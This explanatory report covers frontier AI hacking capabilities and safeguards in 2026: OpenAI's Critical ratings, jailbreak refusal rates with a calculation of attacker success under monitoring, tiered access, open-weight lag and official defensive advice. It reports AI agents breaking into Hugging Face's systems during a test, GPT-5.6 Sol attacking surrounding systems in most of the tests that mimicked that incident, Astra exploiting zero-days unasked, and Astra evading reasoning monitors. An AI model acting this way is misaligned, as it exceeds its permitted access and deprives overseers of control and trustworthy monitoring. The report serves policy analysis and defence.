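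In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The model could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development.

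By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data contained information about the flaws used in that test, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in the same part of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on the second test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

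OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical and called them the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity tasks (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A lower rating would have been hard to defend, since the weaker GPT-6 Astra had already met the Critical threshold.

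The evidence for the rating is good, but the definition requires success in "many" critical systems, and the detailed examples in OpenAI's September post involve only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these examples were representative. AISI's later results on Zero Energy make that judgement look reasonable, and they are more directly relevant to the second condition, which concerns whole attacks.

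### What a threshold does

A threshold commits a company to a response before it knows the result. Without one, a company with a finished product and impatient customers can always find a reason to think the new model is only slightly riskier than the last. Outsiders also know what to expect when there is a threshold, so they can complain if the company does something else.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new, stricter controls. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The framework allows such a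 release if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model got that far. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The rating of OpenAI's best model rose from High in July to Critical in September. This change doesn't by itself show a sudden jump in capability, because gradual progress would also have reached the Critical threshold eventually.

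### How good are the safeguards?

OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) and investigates suspicious accounts. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Monitoring changes this, because every failed attempt may expose the attacker. If an attempt gets through with probability q, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of getting through before a ban is

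q / (q + (1 − q) × b)

With q at 8.5% and b set at 20% for illustration, this is about 32%, however long the attacker keeps trying. With GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, it would be 78%. The calculation overstates how well the safeguards work, because real attackers can open new accounts or split an attack into requests that look harmless, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve steadily either. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 less resistant at first and had to adjust how readily it refuses risky requests, which only partly solved the problem.

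Some safeguards protect against attacks by the model itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up tests in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when testers instruct it to, Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. A clean result on such a test is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding its intentions.

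### One model under two names

Anthropic controls access by selling the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

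This lets Anthropic sell its best model widely without offering everyone its full hacking ability. But someone who completely bypassed Fable's safeguards would have much the same abilities as an approved Mythos customer. The separation therefore depends on how well the safeguards and the checks on applicants work.

OpenAI's version has more tiers. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could make attacks much worse in the wrong hands, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). At the start of December it announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, along with up to $25 million in Amazon cloud credits for protecting critical services, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also keeps its most capable security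 configurations in a separate tier.

These restrictions also hinder defenders. A request to find flaws in code looks the same whoever sends it, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for legitimate security work. Large companies can apply for special access and wait, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not know it exists. Attackers who break the rules don't wait for approval. Restriction therefore helps defence most when the people who get early access repair software that many others use, as Mozilla did.

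### Open models and falling prices

The most serious objection to restricted access is that it doesn't last. A developer can ban a user of its own service, but once it publishes a model's parameters it can't withdraw them, see what people do with them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, according to AISI reporting cited in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC therefore expects open models with hacking skills comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. A good harness may make this happen sooner by improving a weaker model's performance.

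OpenAI's framework says that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This is reasonable, because one developer's safeguards do little if attackers can use a similar model that lacks them. But it also means that the least careful developer can lead others to loosen their rules.

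Prices are also falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

This hardly matters for valuable targets, because a criminal who hopes to steal millions can already afford the $168 it typically cost to run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. It matters more for small targets. Suppose breaking into the London booking company would earn an attacker $2,000, and one attempt in 20 works. Each attempt brings in $100 on average, so at $168 the attacker loses money. If costs fall 13-fold a year, an attempt costs about $58 after five months and $13 after a year, and the company becomes a profitable target without changing anything.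 A real attacker would also have other costs, such as those of collecting the money without getting caught, and Epoch's rate may not apply to hacking.

A delay of four to six months still helps defenders a lot if they use it. In the earlier patching example, nearly every computer that will ever get a patch gets it within four months at the slower rate. The 5% that never get one will still be vulnerable when the open models arrive.

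### What officials advise

In June, the Five Eyes agencies stressed urgency to business leaders, urging them to act early and to be able to "adapt and withstand evolving threats", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Withstanding an attack, unlike preventing one, includes being able to keep working after a break-in.

The NCSC was much more specific in December, in the post it published alongside the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, it advised organisations to start with whatever they expose to the internet, disconnecting anything that doesn't need to be there, monitoring the rest continuously and patching it "within hours (rather than days)". If they can't scan, patch or monitor an old system, they should replace it or take it offline, and assume until then that someone may already have broken in. The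 agency also recommends passkeys (a replacement for passwords), tested backups and practice in responding to attacks. It regards any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government standards, but that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. It also expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

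The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* (2026) warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes known flaws, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous. It tells departments that consistently applying security fundamentals remains their most effective defence. The Australian Signals Directorate has likewise advised that organisations don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves.

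For most organisations this is probably right, because the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described mainly exploit familiar weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy, which had fairly good security, is a reason for some doubt. But nobody was monitoring that network, so the result supports adding detection and response to the basics more than it supports buying a frontier model. Software makers have more reason to use the newest models, because GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in a browser that Mythos Preview had already searched. A developer who relies on an older model may therefore leave flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find.

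The advice to patch within hours also conflicts with Chismon's warning that a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. An organisation that patches 500 internet-facing systems overnight has little time to test the patches. If it first moves 450 of those systems behind a login system or a private network, as the NCSC suggests, it has only 50 to patch urgently and more time to test patches for the rest.
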